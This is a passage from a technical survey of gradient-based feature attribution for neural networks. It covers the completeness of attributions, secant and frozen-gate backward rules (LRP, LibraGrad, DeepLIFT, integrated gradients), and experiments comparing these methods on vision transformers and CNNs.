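Mehri and colleagues conclude that GELU, SiLU, attention, SwiGLU and LayerNorm all break completeness, and that this makes gradients unreliable in transformers. Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition always adds up to the output. The two papers define completeness differently, which explains the apparent contradiction.

Mehri and colleagues call a function FullGrad-complete if gradient × input and the shares of the *stored* biases add up to its output. Srinivas and Fleuret also count whatever is left over, as an implicit bias. None of the examples below has a stored bias, so the last column is what Mehri and colleagues count as a violation and Srinivas and Fleuret count as a bias:

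| Example | Output | Gradient × input | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU at 2 | 1.762 | 2.182 | −0.420 |
| SwiGLU entry | 5.285 | 11.829 | −6.545 |
| LayerNorm, third entry | 1.389 | 0 | 1.389 |
| Softmax, first weight | 0.665 | 0.283 | 0.383 |
| Attention output | 1.575 | 2.424 | −0.849 |

Both papers' calculations would give the same numbers. For a whole network, the completeness error under the stricter definition is the absolute value of the total intercept.

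The stricter definition is more useful for diagnosis because a function can fail it. It identifies layers whose shares don't add up to their output, and Mehri and colleagues use it to decide where to change the backward pass. But the result depends on how the function is written. For positive x, the quotient x/x always equals 1, but its shares add up to 0, so it is incomplete. A stored constant of 1 has the same value and is complete. Both are complete under Srinivas and Fleuret's definition, which every function satisfies.

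### How far the leftover resembles a bias

"Bias" is an acceptable name for the intercept of a single GELU unit, because the intercept never exceeds 0.294 in magnitude and nearly vanishes when the pre-activation is far from zero. Mehri and colleagues switched off their corrections one at a time in an image model. Leaving gated activations such as GELU and SiLU uncorrected barely changed the explanations, while leaving LayerNorm uncorrected harmed them most. They attribute the small effect of the activations to units that often operate in their saturated, nearly linear regions. The test measured the quality of explanations, so it only indirectly supports treating the intercepts as minor.

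The name "bias" is misleading for the intercept of a normalisation layer. LayerNorm's intercept equals its output, so it varies with the input even when the layer's parameters are fixed. Reversing the input from (1, 2, 6) to (6, 2, 1) changes the third output from 1.389 to −0.926. Gradient × input sums to zero in both cases, so the "bias" accounts for the entire change.

This also makes the rule for dividing the bias share among the features more important. In the earlier two-input example, the bias share was 0.842 of an output of 3.023, so the choice of rule affected a limited part of the explanation. In a transformer that normalises its final vector, nearly the whole logit can end up in the bias share, and the rule would then largely determine the explanation.

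## Replacing the tangent with a line that has no intercept

The methods described so far use the derivative at every unit and then have to account for the intercept. Another approach leaves the forward pass unchanged but avoids the intercept by replacing each activation function's derivative in the backward pass with a different slope, chosen so that slope times pre-activation equals the unit's output.

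### The secant through the origin

The remainder σ(z) − mz from the earlier comparison of slopes is zero only if

m = σ(z)/z.

The secant through the origin and the point (z, σ(z)) has slope σ(z)/z. For GELU and SiLU, this slope is the gate, which is Φ(z) for GELU and the sigmoid s(z) for SiLU. The secant slope omits the derivative's extra term for the change in the gate, so using it means freezing the gate, or treating it as a constant in the backward pass.

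| Activation | Derivative at −2 | Secant slope at −2 | Derivative at 2 | Secant slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 0.071 | 0.482 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| SiLU | −0.091 | 0.119 | 1.091 | 0.881 |
| GELU | −0.085 | 0.023 | 1.085 | 0.977 |

For ReLU, the tangent and secant slopes are equal, so the secant rule changes nothing. The slopes differ by at most 0.242 for GELU and 0.224 for SiLU. The difference is much larger for tanh at these points, because the tangent leaves a large part of a saturated unit's output in the intercept, while the secant rule assigns that part to the inputs.

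The secant rule is also a way of distributing the intercept. It gives each term of the pre-activation a part of the intercept in proportion to the term's size and sign. In the two-input example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·SiLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 0.5 at (1, 1), the terms are 2 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and 1 from the inner bias. They add up to 2, so their fractions are 1, −0.5 and 0.5. The intercept's share was −0.840. Adding the three parts of it to the tangent shares gives

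- x₁: 4.363 − 0.840 = 3.523
- x₂: −2.182 + 0.420 = −1.762
- inner bias: 2.182 − 0.420 = 1.762

The secant slope of 0.881 gives these shares directly. Fractions of this kind become very large when the terms nearly cancel, which made the earlier rule for redistributing LRP's biases unstable. They don't cause instability here for GELU and SiLU, because the intercept shrinks with z² as z approaches zero.

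### LRP's identity rule and how to implement it

LRP normally passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which Arras and colleagues call the identity rule. They prove that this is equivalent to the secant rule. If q is the gradient at the unit's output, the output has relevance σ(z)q. The secant rule multiplies q by σ(z)/z to get the gradient at the pre-activation z, and multiplying that gradient by z gives the pre-activation the same relevance, σ(z)q.

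Their implementation replaces the activation function with one line, here in the notation of the software library PyTorch:

`y = z * (act(z) / z).detach()`

`detach` makes PyTorch treat a value as a constant when it computes gradients. The forward pass still returns act(z), but the backward pass multiplies by act(z)/z. Ordinary gradient × input on the modified network then gives the LRP shares. For SiLU, `z * sigmoid(z).detach()` has the same effect without the division.

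The first version needs a special case at z = 0, where it divides zero by zero. Arras and colleagues suggest setting the output to the constant 0, which also makes the gradient 0. This doesn't change the total, since the unit contributes nothing, but it can change individual shares. For example, suppose the pre-activation is the sum of 2 and −2, and the gradient at the output is 1. A frozen SiLU gate of 0.5 gives these terms 1 and −1, while the constant gives both 0.

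Linear layers need no changes, because gradient × input already follows LRP's basic rule there. It also avoids the small number ε that LRP software adds to denominators. Adding ε can weaken the shares when a denominator is small. Arras and colleagues found this approach 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that overrides the backward function of every layer.

### Functions that are not zero at zero

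A secant through the origin works only if σ(0) = 0, which is true of GELU, SiLU and tanh. As z approaches zero, their secant slopes approach σ′(0), which is 0.5 for GELU and SiLU and 1 for tanh.

The sigmoid and softplus do not meet this condition. The sigmoid is 0.5025 at z = 0.01, which gives a secant slope of about 50. If a pre-activation of 0.01 is the sum of 2 and −1.99, these terms get shares of about 100.5 and −100.0 of an output of only 0.5. At z = −0.01 the slope is about −50, and it is negative for every negative z even though the sigmoid rises everywhere. Softplus behaves the same way, with a slope of about 70 at z = 0.01.

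The remedy is to count σ(0) as a bias and draw the secant from the point (0, σ(0)):

σ(z) = σ(0) + z · (σ(z) − σ(0))/z.

At z = 2, the sigmoid then has a constant of 0.5 and a slope of 0.190, and softplus has a constant of 0.693 and a slope of 0.717. The constant still accounts for part of the output. But unlike the tangent's intercept, it is the same for every input, so one could store it in the network as an ordinary bias.

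### Freezing parts of a transformer

Mehri and colleagues' LibraGrad extends frozen gates to the other layers of a transformer. It relies on two results about a product f₁f₂. If gradient × input and the stored biases account fully for both factors, the plain gradient counts the product twice, once through each factor. Multiplying these counts by a and b gives (a + b) times the product, which is correct whenever a + b = 1. If they account fully for only one factor, the method can freeze the other and pass the gradient through the one they account for.

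| Layer | LibraGrad's backward rule |
|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU | The gate is constant |
| Attention | The attention weights are constant |
| LayerNorm | The denominator is constant |
| SwiGLU | Each of the two branches has a factor of ½ |

With its denominator held constant, LayerNorm only subtracts the mean and rescales the result. For the third output of the earlier vector (1, 2, 6), where the tangent's shares added up to zero, LibraGrad gives the three entries shares of −0.154, −0.309 and 1.852, which add up to the output of 1.389.

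Constant attention weights likewise turn attention into a fixed weighted average of the values. In the earlier example with tokens 2, 1 and 0, the layer's output for the middle token was 1.575:

| | Token 2 | Token 1 | Token 0 | Intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 1.896 | 0.528 | 0 | −0.849 | 1.575 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.330 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 | 1.575 |

The middle token loses more than half of its share. Its query determines all three scores, and this role accounts for 0.424 of its tangent share. The frozen rule assigns no credit for that role, so a word that matters only because it directs attention to other words can get a share near zero.

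### Why completeness does not fix a and b

An activation function has one input, so the requirement that nothing be left over determines its slope. A product has two, and the same requirement leaves a choice. Take SiLU(2x₁) · 3x₂ at (1, 1), which equals 5.285. With SiLU's gate frozen, x₁ gets a · 5.285 and x₂ gets b · 5.285:

| a | b | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | 2.642 | 2.642 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.285 | 0 |
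| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.285 |
| 2 | −1 | 10.570 | −5.285 |

Mehri and colleagues' theorem allows all four rows. An equal split is natural when neither factor has a special role, but with three or more factors the result depends on the order of multiplication, as in the earlier x₁x₂x₃ example. In attention, LibraGrad assigns all the attribution to the values because the softmax weights are not complete, whereas AttnLRP uses the equal split. Arras and colleagues implement that split by detaching half of the product, which leaves each factor with half of its usual gradient.

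### The detached Jacobian

If every nonlinear layer follows one of these rules, the backward pass at a given input is the same as for a chain of fixed linear maps. Multiplying the maps together gives one matrix for each input token. If the network also has no stored biases, multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the network's output exactly. The combined matrix is called a detached Jacobian (a Jacobian is the matrix of all the derivatives of a vector-valued function).

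Explaining one logit requires only one row of the matrix, which takes one backward pass. Computing the whole matrix takes one pass for each entry of the output vector. If a model normalises its final token vector, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by that vector gives zero, while multiplying the detached Jacobian by it gives the logits.

The detached Jacobian reproduces the output exactly at one input, but this doesn't make the network locally affine. Even a small change in the input changes the gates, attention weights and denominators, which changes the matrix. Other matrices can also reproduce the same output, because each product allows a choice of a and b.

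### Secants from a reference input

DeepLIFT, the 2017 method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also replaces the derivative with a secant but lets the user choose where the secant starts. The user picks a reference input, and the network computes the reference pre-activation z′ of every unit. At each activation function, the Rescale rule then uses the slope

(σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′).

If z and z′ are nearly equal, the method uses the derivative to avoid dividing by a very small number. The secant does not have to pass through the origin, so the rule also works for the sigmoid and softplus. When z′ = 0 and σ(0) = 0, the secant's slope reduces to σ(z)/z.

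Stored biases get no shares because they cancel in the difference z − z′, but they still affect the result by determining where on the curve each secant begins and ends. In the two-input example with a reference of (0, 0), the inner bias makes z′ equal to 1, so the slope is 1.762 − 0.731 = 1.031. If z′ were 0 instead, the secant would start at the origin and have a slope of 0.881.

For a single unit whose pre-activation moves steadily from z′ to z, the average derivative that integrated gradients uses is the slope of the secant between them. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients therefore give the same result in this example. The usual approximation of integrated gradients with 50 points gives feature shares that add up to 2.064 instead of 2.061.

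In deeper networks the two methods can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, whereas integrated gradients averages their product. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

is 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (2, 2). DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½ for the inner ReLU and ⅔ for the outer one, so x₁ gets 0.667 and x₂ gets 1.333. On the straight path, both ReLUs switch on halfway, and from there f is equally sensitive to both features. Integrated gradients therefore gives each of them 1. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule converges to integrated gradients when the input changes in small increments. Applying DeepLIFT to many short steps along the path and adding up the results would thus close the gap.

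### The baseline as a new source of remainder

Neither method has intercepts to distribute, but the output at the baseline remains unexplained. In the SiLU example, f(0, 0) = 0.962 comes entirely from the stored biases and the activation function. Other baselines leave other amounts:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.962 | 4.122 | −2.061 | 2.061 |
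| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 3.523 | 0 | 3.523 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 5.285 | −1.762 | 3.523 |
| (0, 0.585) | 0 | 3.815 | −0.792 | 3.023 |
| (0.5, 0) | 3.023 | 2.182 | −2.182 | 0 |

The second and third baselines have the same output, so the features' shares add up to the same total, but each baseline divides it differently. The fourth has an output of zero, so the two shares add up to the whole output. This is no reason to prefer it, because every input with 2x₁ − x₂ = −0.585 has an output of zero, and each would divide the total differently. The last baseline has the same output as the input, so the features' shares add up to zero.

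Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits, they use an all-zero reference because zero is the background. For DNA sequences, they use either the expected frequencies of the four letters or the average over several shuffled copies of the sequence. The user has to make these choices because the network doesn't determine what counts as absence. Sarpong and Commey therefore want every study to report its reference, its path and its rule for passing amounts backwards.

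The secant also doesn't solve problems caused by using a single slope per unit. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with the minimum of two inputs, which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 2), with a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives x₂ the whole output of 2 and x₁ nothing, although the result depends on comparing both. The tangent and the secant through the origin give the same attributions here because the only activation is a ReLU. A variant of DeepLIFT addresses this by allowing different slopes for positive and negative contributions.

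### Three explanations of one prediction

At (1, 1), the two-input SiLU network outputs 3.023. The three approaches explain it as follows:

| Rule | SiLU slope | x₁ | x₂ | Features together | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 1.091 | 4.363 | −2.182 | 2.182 | 0.842 |
| Secant through the origin | 0.881 | 3.523 | −1.762 | 1.762 | 1.262 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.031 | 4.122 | −2.061 | 2.061 | 0.962 |

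The remainders differ in content as well as size. Under the tangent, the remainder consists of 1.682 from the two stored biases and −0.840 from the intercept. Under the origin secant, it consists only of the stored biases' contributions, 1.762 and −0.5. Under integrated gradients, it is the output at the baseline. The origin secant is the only rule designed to eliminate the intercept, but it leaves the largest remainder because the negative intercept offsets part of the biases' contribution under the tangent.

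Each of the three rules applies one slope to both features, so x₁'s share is always −2 times x₂'s. The choice of rule changes the ratio between features' shares only when the features reach the output through different units.

For comparison, we can set one feature to zero and run the network again. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3.523, exactly its share under the origin secant, because the pre-activation becomes zero, where the secant meets the curve. Removing x₂ raises the output by 2.192, so its effect on the prediction is −2.192. The tangent's −2.182 is closest to that, and the origin secant's −1.762 is furthest away. Neither slope is generally better at predicting the effect of removing a feature.

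### What the altered slope no longer measures

The derivative describes how the output responds to a small change in the input, but an altered slope generally doesn't. In the LayerNorm example, the frozen rule gives the third output a slope of 0.309 with respect to the third entry, 28 times the true derivative of 0.011. Raising that entry from 6 to 7 raises the output by only 0.008.

The slope of the replacement line can even have the wrong sign. The earlier function SiLU(−SiLU(x)) has no stored biases and only one feature, and its output at x = 2 is −0.258. A rule that attributes the full output must therefore give x all of the −0.258, which implies a slope of −0.129. The true derivative is 0.080, and raising x to 2.1 raises the output to −0.250. Anyone who used frozen-gate shares to decide whether to raise or lower x would choose the wrong direction here.

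Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, warn that modified backward passes such as LibraGrad's require careful interpretation. Their method weights the exact gradients along a path, so its theoretical guarantees apply to the model as deployed. They nevertheless suggest combining their weighting with LibraGrad's corrected gradients.

The main defence of altered slopes is that they describe the calculation that produced the output. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, write a network without biases as f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) is the matrix the network applies to the current input. W(x) includes the effects of gates, attention weights and normalisation statistics. Their explanation, the pullback, is the row of W(x) for the chosen logit, which in a linear model is the weight vector.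 The gradient adds terms for how W(x) would change if x changed, and Satkiewicz and colleagues think those terms don't belong in a generalisation of the weight vector.

Using a line with no intercept is reasonable for a SiLU unit. At z = 2 the unit passes on 88% of its pre-activation, and someone explaining its output may want that percentage rather than the output's rate of change. The argument is weaker for products of two signals. The product x₁x₂ can be read as x₂ acting on x₁ or as x₁ acting on x₂, and the multiplication doesn't determine which factor belongs to W(x). Treating attention weights as part of the matrix and values as the signal is a convention, though a plausible one.

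Satkiewicz and colleagues also use pullbacks to alter images, by repeatedly moving the input in the pullback's direction. Each step would always raise the chosen class's score if W(x) stayed constant, but W(x) changes with the image, so they compute a new pullback after every step and typically take only five steps.

### Softened gates

Freezing gates has no effect in a ReLU network because the gate is already constant on either side of zero. For these networks, Satkiewicz and colleagues propose softening the gate in the backward pass, which smooths out the jumps in the explanation when a unit switches on or off. If the pre-activations of similar inputs follow a normal distribution around z with standard deviation τ, the average gate is Φ(z/τ). They use a smooth gate of this kind and treat τ as an adjustable temperature, which they set to 0.6 in their experiments. They soften max-pooling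 in a similar way.

The smooth gate makes the explanation vary smoothly, but the attributions no longer sum exactly because the gate brings back a remainder that ReLU did not have. With the normal version and a temperature of 0.6, a ReLU unit at z = 1 has a backward slope of 0.952, so 0.048 of its output is left over. At z = −0.3 the unit outputs 0 but its slope is 0.309, so its inputs get a total of −0.093 and the remainder is 0.093. In effect, the rule explains a network of rescaled GELU units with frozen gates, evaluated at the ReLU network's pre-activations.

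The same formula could soften SiLU's gate further, by replacing s(z) with s(z/τ), but Satkiewicz and colleagues don't change gates that are already smooth. They reason that averaging each gate separately is valid only if pre-activations vary independently, which is less plausible in networks with attention and LayerNorm. Their implementation also leaves out the contributions of stored biases, so even with unsoftened gates, the shares it computes may not add up to the logit.

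### Training without biases

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) made gradient × input complete for ReLU networks by training them without biases. This doesn't suffice with GELU or SiLU, because the tangent's intercept depends on the pre-activation and can be nonzero even without a stored bias. Without its two biases, the example becomes f(x₁, x₂) = 2·SiLU(2x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), the pre-activation is 1 and the output is 1.462. Gradient × input gives 3.711 to x₁ and −1.855 to x₂. Their sum is 1.855, which is 27% too high, and the intercept of −0.393 accounts for the difference.

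The scaling property that made the ReLU case work is also missing. Doubling both features raises the output to 3.523 rather than doubling it to 2.924. Integrated gradients therefore doesn't reduce to gradient × input, and the saving in computation that motivated the 2021 design disappears.

Removing the biases makes the secant methods agree. With an all-zero reference, every reference pre-activation in such a network is zero, provided that σ(0) = 0. DeepLIFT's slope at each unit is then σ(z)/z, the same as under LRP's identity rule, and the output at the baseline is zero. Both methods attribute 2.924 to x₁ and −1.462 to x₂, which sum to the output. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same two numbers here because there is only one hidden unit. With more layers, its attributions would still sum to the output but could differ from those of the other two methods.

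## How accurate the methods are

An attribution can be accurate in three senses: its shares add up to the output, the local linear model behind it (the slopes and a constant) predicts the output for nearby inputs, or removing the features with the largest shares changes the prediction most. A method that does well in one sense can do badly in another.

The two-input network f(x₁, x₂) = 2·SiLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 0.5 gives an example. At (1, 1) its output is 3.023, and both the tangent and the secant through the origin account for all of it once the constants count. If x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ changes, the two linear models predict different outputs:

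| New value of x₁ | Actual output | Tangent | Origin secant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.461 | 3.460 | 3.376 |
| 1.5 | 5.215 | 5.205 | 4.785 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.340 | −0.5 |

The tangent is better for small steps, and the secant is better when x₁ is removed. The experiments below measure completeness and the effects of removal, so they provide little evidence about predictions for nearby inputs.

### Completeness error in transformers

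Mehri and colleagues measured the completeness error of seven vision transformers, using the logit of the predicted class. Their FullGrad adds the shares of the stored biases to gradient × input but leaves out the intercepts:

| Model | Gradient × input | FullGrad | FullGrad with LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 13.6 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| EVA2-S | 8.9 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| BEiT2-L | 9.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
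| FlexiViT-L | 7.1 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP-L | 9.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| CLIP-H | 1.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| DeiT3-H | 8.6 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 8.3 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

Adding the stored biases would reduce the error to zero in a ReLU network, but it increased the error in five of the seven models here. The FullGrad column also shows the size of the total intercept in real networks, because this version leaves out only the intercepts. The error is unlikely to come from a forgotten constant, which would normally have produced an error in the last column too.

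The measurements don't separate the intercepts of activation functions from those of LayerNorm, attention and products. They are also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the logits. A map that assigns zero to every feature has an error equal to the absolute value of the logit, so an error of 11 could be better or worse than that of an all-zero map.

For integrated gradients, Mehri and colleagues compared the sum of the shares with the difference between the model's output and its output at a zero baseline. The average error was 6.2 with 50 points on the path, although the exact version of the method would have none. Sarpong and Commey asked in 2026 that studies report their reference, path and backward rule, which is useful here because readers need the reference to know what total the shares should reach.

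### How much the biases contribute to a classification

A large bias share need not affect which class wins, because a constant that raises every logit equally leaves the prediction unchanged. In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang and colleagues tested the effect on classification directly. They split each image's local linear model into its gradient part, w·x, and its bias part, b, and used each part alone to classify the test images. They also trained separate networks without biases. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

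| Data set | Full model | Gradient part alone | Bias part alone | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

Random guessing would be about 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of ten kinds of clothing, and 1% on CIFAR-100. The bias part alone does much better than guessing because the input determines which biases reach the output. On Fashion-MNIST, the bias part is a poor classifier by itself, but leaving it out still lowers accuracy by 18.6 percentage points. The network learned its weights and biases together, so the gradient part won't necessarily classify well alone.

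Networks trained without biases lost only 0.6 to 4.0 points. Biases can therefore strongly affect the predictions of a network that has them, even if a network trained without them could do nearly as well.

Grabska-Barwińska's survey of ImageNet classifiers seems to suggest the opposite, since most networks without batch normalisation kept nearly all their accuracy when she set their biases to zero. However, the two experiments used different networks and data, and they also differed in method. Wang and colleagues dropped only the constants and kept the pattern of active units from the original run, while Grabska-Barwińska ran the network again, so the pattern could change too.

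The gradient part of a function's output can differ from the output the function gives with its biases set to zero. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has an output of 0.5 and a slope of 1 at x = 0.5, so the gradient part (slope times input) is 0.5. With both biases set to zero, the output is −ReLU(−0.5) = 0.

Biases can also contribute to the logits even when removing them rarely changes the predicted class, so accuracy alone can miss their effect. In the networks that stayed accurate without their biases, Grabska-Barwińska found that the new logits were close to the old ones multiplied by a constant below 1. This keeps the classes in the same order but makes the network's predictions less confident.

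These accuracies don't measure whether a map of the bias share highlights the right pixels. Wang and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, between 55.2% and 59.4% of the top 10% of pixels in their bias maps were missing from the gradient attribution, depending on how the bias was divided. They take this as evidence that the two maps complement each other. If the gradient attribution was also limited to its top 10% of pixels, about 90% would be missing if the maps were unrelated, so the two maps overlapped much more than they would by chance. The pixels found only in the bias maps could be useful information or noise.

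### Changing one digit into another

The digit-flip test, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced with DeepLIFT in 2017, checks whether an attribution map distinguishes between classes. To turn an 8 into a 3, the experimenter computes attributions for both digits and removes the pixels whose attribution for 8 most exceeds their attribution for 3. The experimenter subtracts the logit for 3 from the logit for 8 before and after the removal, and the score is how much this difference falls. If it falls from 6 to −1, the score is 7. Higher scores are better.

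Wang and colleagues found that bias backpropagation, their method for dividing the bias share among the pixels, distinguished between classes about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The result supports their claim that the bias share contains information about particular classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret ran a similar test with FullGrad, which did poorly when it used absolute values. A version that kept the signs did better, and also outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients. Signs matter in this test because pixels that count against 8 should stay in the image, and a map of absolute values can't distinguish them from pixels that count in favour of 8.

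### Removing pixels and retraining

Pixel-removal tests black out part of an image and measure how the output changes. The obvious version removes the pixels that a map ranks highest first and looks for a large change. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried this with the image classifier VGG-16, they found that for several methods, removing the top-ranked pixels had nearly the same effect as removing pixels at random. They blame the artificial edges around black pixels, which can change the network's output wherever they appear.

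"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" tested FullGrad and other methods by removing the pixels each method ranked lowest. A smaller change in the output indicates a better ranking. The test used the ImageNet validation images and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, and measured the relative change in the output for the most confident class. FullGrad caused less change than the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) and Grad-CAM (which uses gradients to combine the channels of a late convolutional layer).

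Their second test was remove and retrain. For each method, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in every CIFAR-100 image and trained a new nine-layer VGG network on the altered images. Because the new network sees black pixels throughout training, it can learn to cope with the artificial edges they create. Low accuracy then suggests that the removed pixels contained information needed for the task. FullGrad reduced accuracy the most, on average over three runs.

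Retraining changes what the test measures. The new network may use clues that the original one ignored, or even the positions of the missing pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge. Low accuracy after retraining shows that the removed pixels were useful for recognising the images, but not necessarily that the original network relied on them.

The results also depend on how FullGrad turns the shares into a picture, so the tests evaluate a decomposition together with its image processing. Keeping the signs, which had helped in the digit-flip test, worsened the results of both removal tests. On MNIST, pixel-removal results were much better without rescaling each channel to run from 0 to 1, but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100.

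Both main experiments used ReLU networks, so every activation intercept was zero, and FullGrad's scores don't show whether adding intercepts improves a map.

### Bias shares or several layers

Unlike gradient × input, FullGrad includes biases and combines information from many layers. Grabska-Barwińska separated these two changes by building maps from each layer's gradient × activation instead of its bias shares.

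Her test removes pixels until the predicted class changes and records how much of the image has gone:

e = 1 − ‖xₛ‖/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the original image's pixel vector and ‖xₛ‖ is its length after the removal. If the length falls from 100 to 80, e is 0.2. She then subtracts the result for a map that the same method produced for a different image. This map has similar textures and values but doesn't match the picture, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of artificial edges.

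The comparison with mismatched maps is essential when the test removes the highest-ranked pixels first. In VGG-16, removing about 4% of the image changed the class whichever method had produced the map, and only this comparison revealed differences between the methods.

When she removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, maps from gradient × activation did better than maps from bias shares in every layer of VGG-16. A sum of maps from the top three layers did better than FullGrad, and adding more layers improved it further. Adding gradient × input for the pixels made the sum worse. Her version of FullGrad combined the biases by layer rather than by channel, so it wasn't an exact copy of the original. Still, the results support her explanation that FullGrad works well because it combines layers, not because its decomposition is exact.

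When she retrained ResNet-50 without biases, as described earlier, gradient × activation became complete, but the best maps, which came from the top two layers, did not improve. When the least important pixels were removed first, about 10% more of the image could be removed using these maps than using mismatched maps, compared with about 2% more for the plain gradient.

The retraining experiment is a limited test of completeness because, in the top two layers, the attributions before and after retraining were highly correlated. Correlation ignores a map's overall size and average value, so the maps in these layers could sum to very different totals while highlighting nearly the same places. Completeness therefore had little opportunity to improve them. The correlation fell to about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer. In most of the middle layers, where the maps changed more than in the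 top two, the signed maps did improve.

### Removing image patches from transformers

A vision transformer represents image patches as separate tokens, so an experimenter can remove patches instead of painting them black. Mehri and colleagues did this wherever the model allowed it, and kept the positions of the remaining patches. Painting a patch black can leave a dark object almost unchanged, and the model can still use the patch's token to store intermediate results.

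The deletion test removes the highest-ranked patches first and measures how often the model still predicts its original class. The score is 100 minus the average of this percentage over all stages of removal, so a higher score means the predictions changed sooner. On the ViT-B model, removing patches in random order scored an average of 26.9 across four data sets.

FullGrad+, an extension of FullGrad, adds gradient × activation at the input of every layer to the shares of the stored biases. Mehri and colleagues compared it and gradient × input with and without LibraGrad, which freezes or rescales parts of the backward pass:

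| Data set | Gradient × input | With LibraGrad | FullGrad+ | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.4 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 63.1 |
| ImageNet-Hard | 67.6 | 68.8 | 80.1 | 87.6 |
| MURA (X-rays) | 25.5 | 21.6 | 32.8 | 43.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 20.4 | 23.5 | 35.3 | 57.3 |
| Average | 37.0 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 62.8 |

LibraGrad raised the score of FullGrad+ by 14.7 points, but that of gradient × input by only 1.1. On the X-rays, it lowered the score of gradient × input by almost four points, so the claim by Mehri and colleagues that LibraGrad universally improves gradient-based methods is too strong. On BEiT2-L, it also lowered the score of TokenTM, which combines gradients with attention weights, from 39.6 to 38.3.

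The ViT-B results may understate how much correct backward rules help gradient × input. The method's average score over the seven models in the table of completeness errors rose from 30.7 to 45.1, and its score on EVA2-S nearly doubled, from 32.3 to 64.1. FullGrad+ rose from 40.6 to 64.2. Correct backward rules evidently help even without extra layers, but combining layers adds another large gain, as it did in Grabska-Barwińska's work on VGG-16.

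Averaging gradients along a path was less effective than LibraGrad. On ViT-L, integrated gradients raised the score of gradient × input from 33.9 to 35.9, while LibraGrad raised it to 40.5. FullGrad+ scored 45.1 on its own, 42.1 with path averaging and 62.4 with LibraGrad.

### The effect of the activation rule alone

LibraGrad changes several operations at once, so these gains don't show how much the intercepts of activation functions matter. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Mehri and colleagues measured the effect of each correction on EVA2-S by switching off individual corrections. They also compared each map with the object's outline and calculated its average precision, which is high when the pixels inside the outline rank above those outside it.

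| Version of FullGrad+ | Deletion score | Agreement with outlines |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Activation functions uncorrected | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Stored biases left out | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| SwiGLU products uncorrected | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Attention uncorrected | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| LayerNorm uncorrected | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Attention and LayerNorm uncorrected | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| No corrections | 48.0 | 51.5 |

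Leaving the activation functions uncorrected, which means using the tangent slope without the intercept, lowered the deletion score by 0.1. This drop is no larger than the upper bound on the score's standard deviation. Ignoring the activation intercepts barely worsened the ranking of patches, at least on this model. None of the versions adds the intercepts to the map as extra biases, so the experiment doesn't test that method.

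The loss from switching off one correction depends on which others are active. Leaving LayerNorm uncorrected reduced the deletion score to 49.9, but leaving attention uncorrected as well brought it back up to 61.2. The small loss from leaving activation functions uncorrected might therefore be larger with a different combination of corrections or in a different model.

The two measures also differ on LayerNorm. Its correction is by far the most important for deletion, but for agreement with outlines it matters about as much as the corrections for attention and products. An outline shows where the object is, but a classifier may use the background or only part of the object. Mehri and colleagues regard the comparison with outlines as a sanity check without a strong theoretical justification.

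### The dispute over completeness

Mehri and colleagues consider completeness crucial for attributions that reflect the model's behaviour, while Grabska-Barwińska considers it inessential for interpretability. Both can point to supporting results partly because removal tests use only the order of the features. Multiplying every share by the same positive number changes the total but not the order. If an image's shares add up to 2 and its logit is 10, multiplying the shares by 5 brings the completeness error to zero without changing the deletion score.

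The average results on the seven transformers show that the two measures can agree very little. DecompX carries each token's contribution forward through the network, and "LRP, frozen attention" in this table is the 2022 version of LRP by Ali and colleagues.

| Method | Completeness error | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.3 | 30.7 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 |
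| DecompX | 199.1 | 42.0 |
| LRP, frozen attention | 216.1 | 39.8 |

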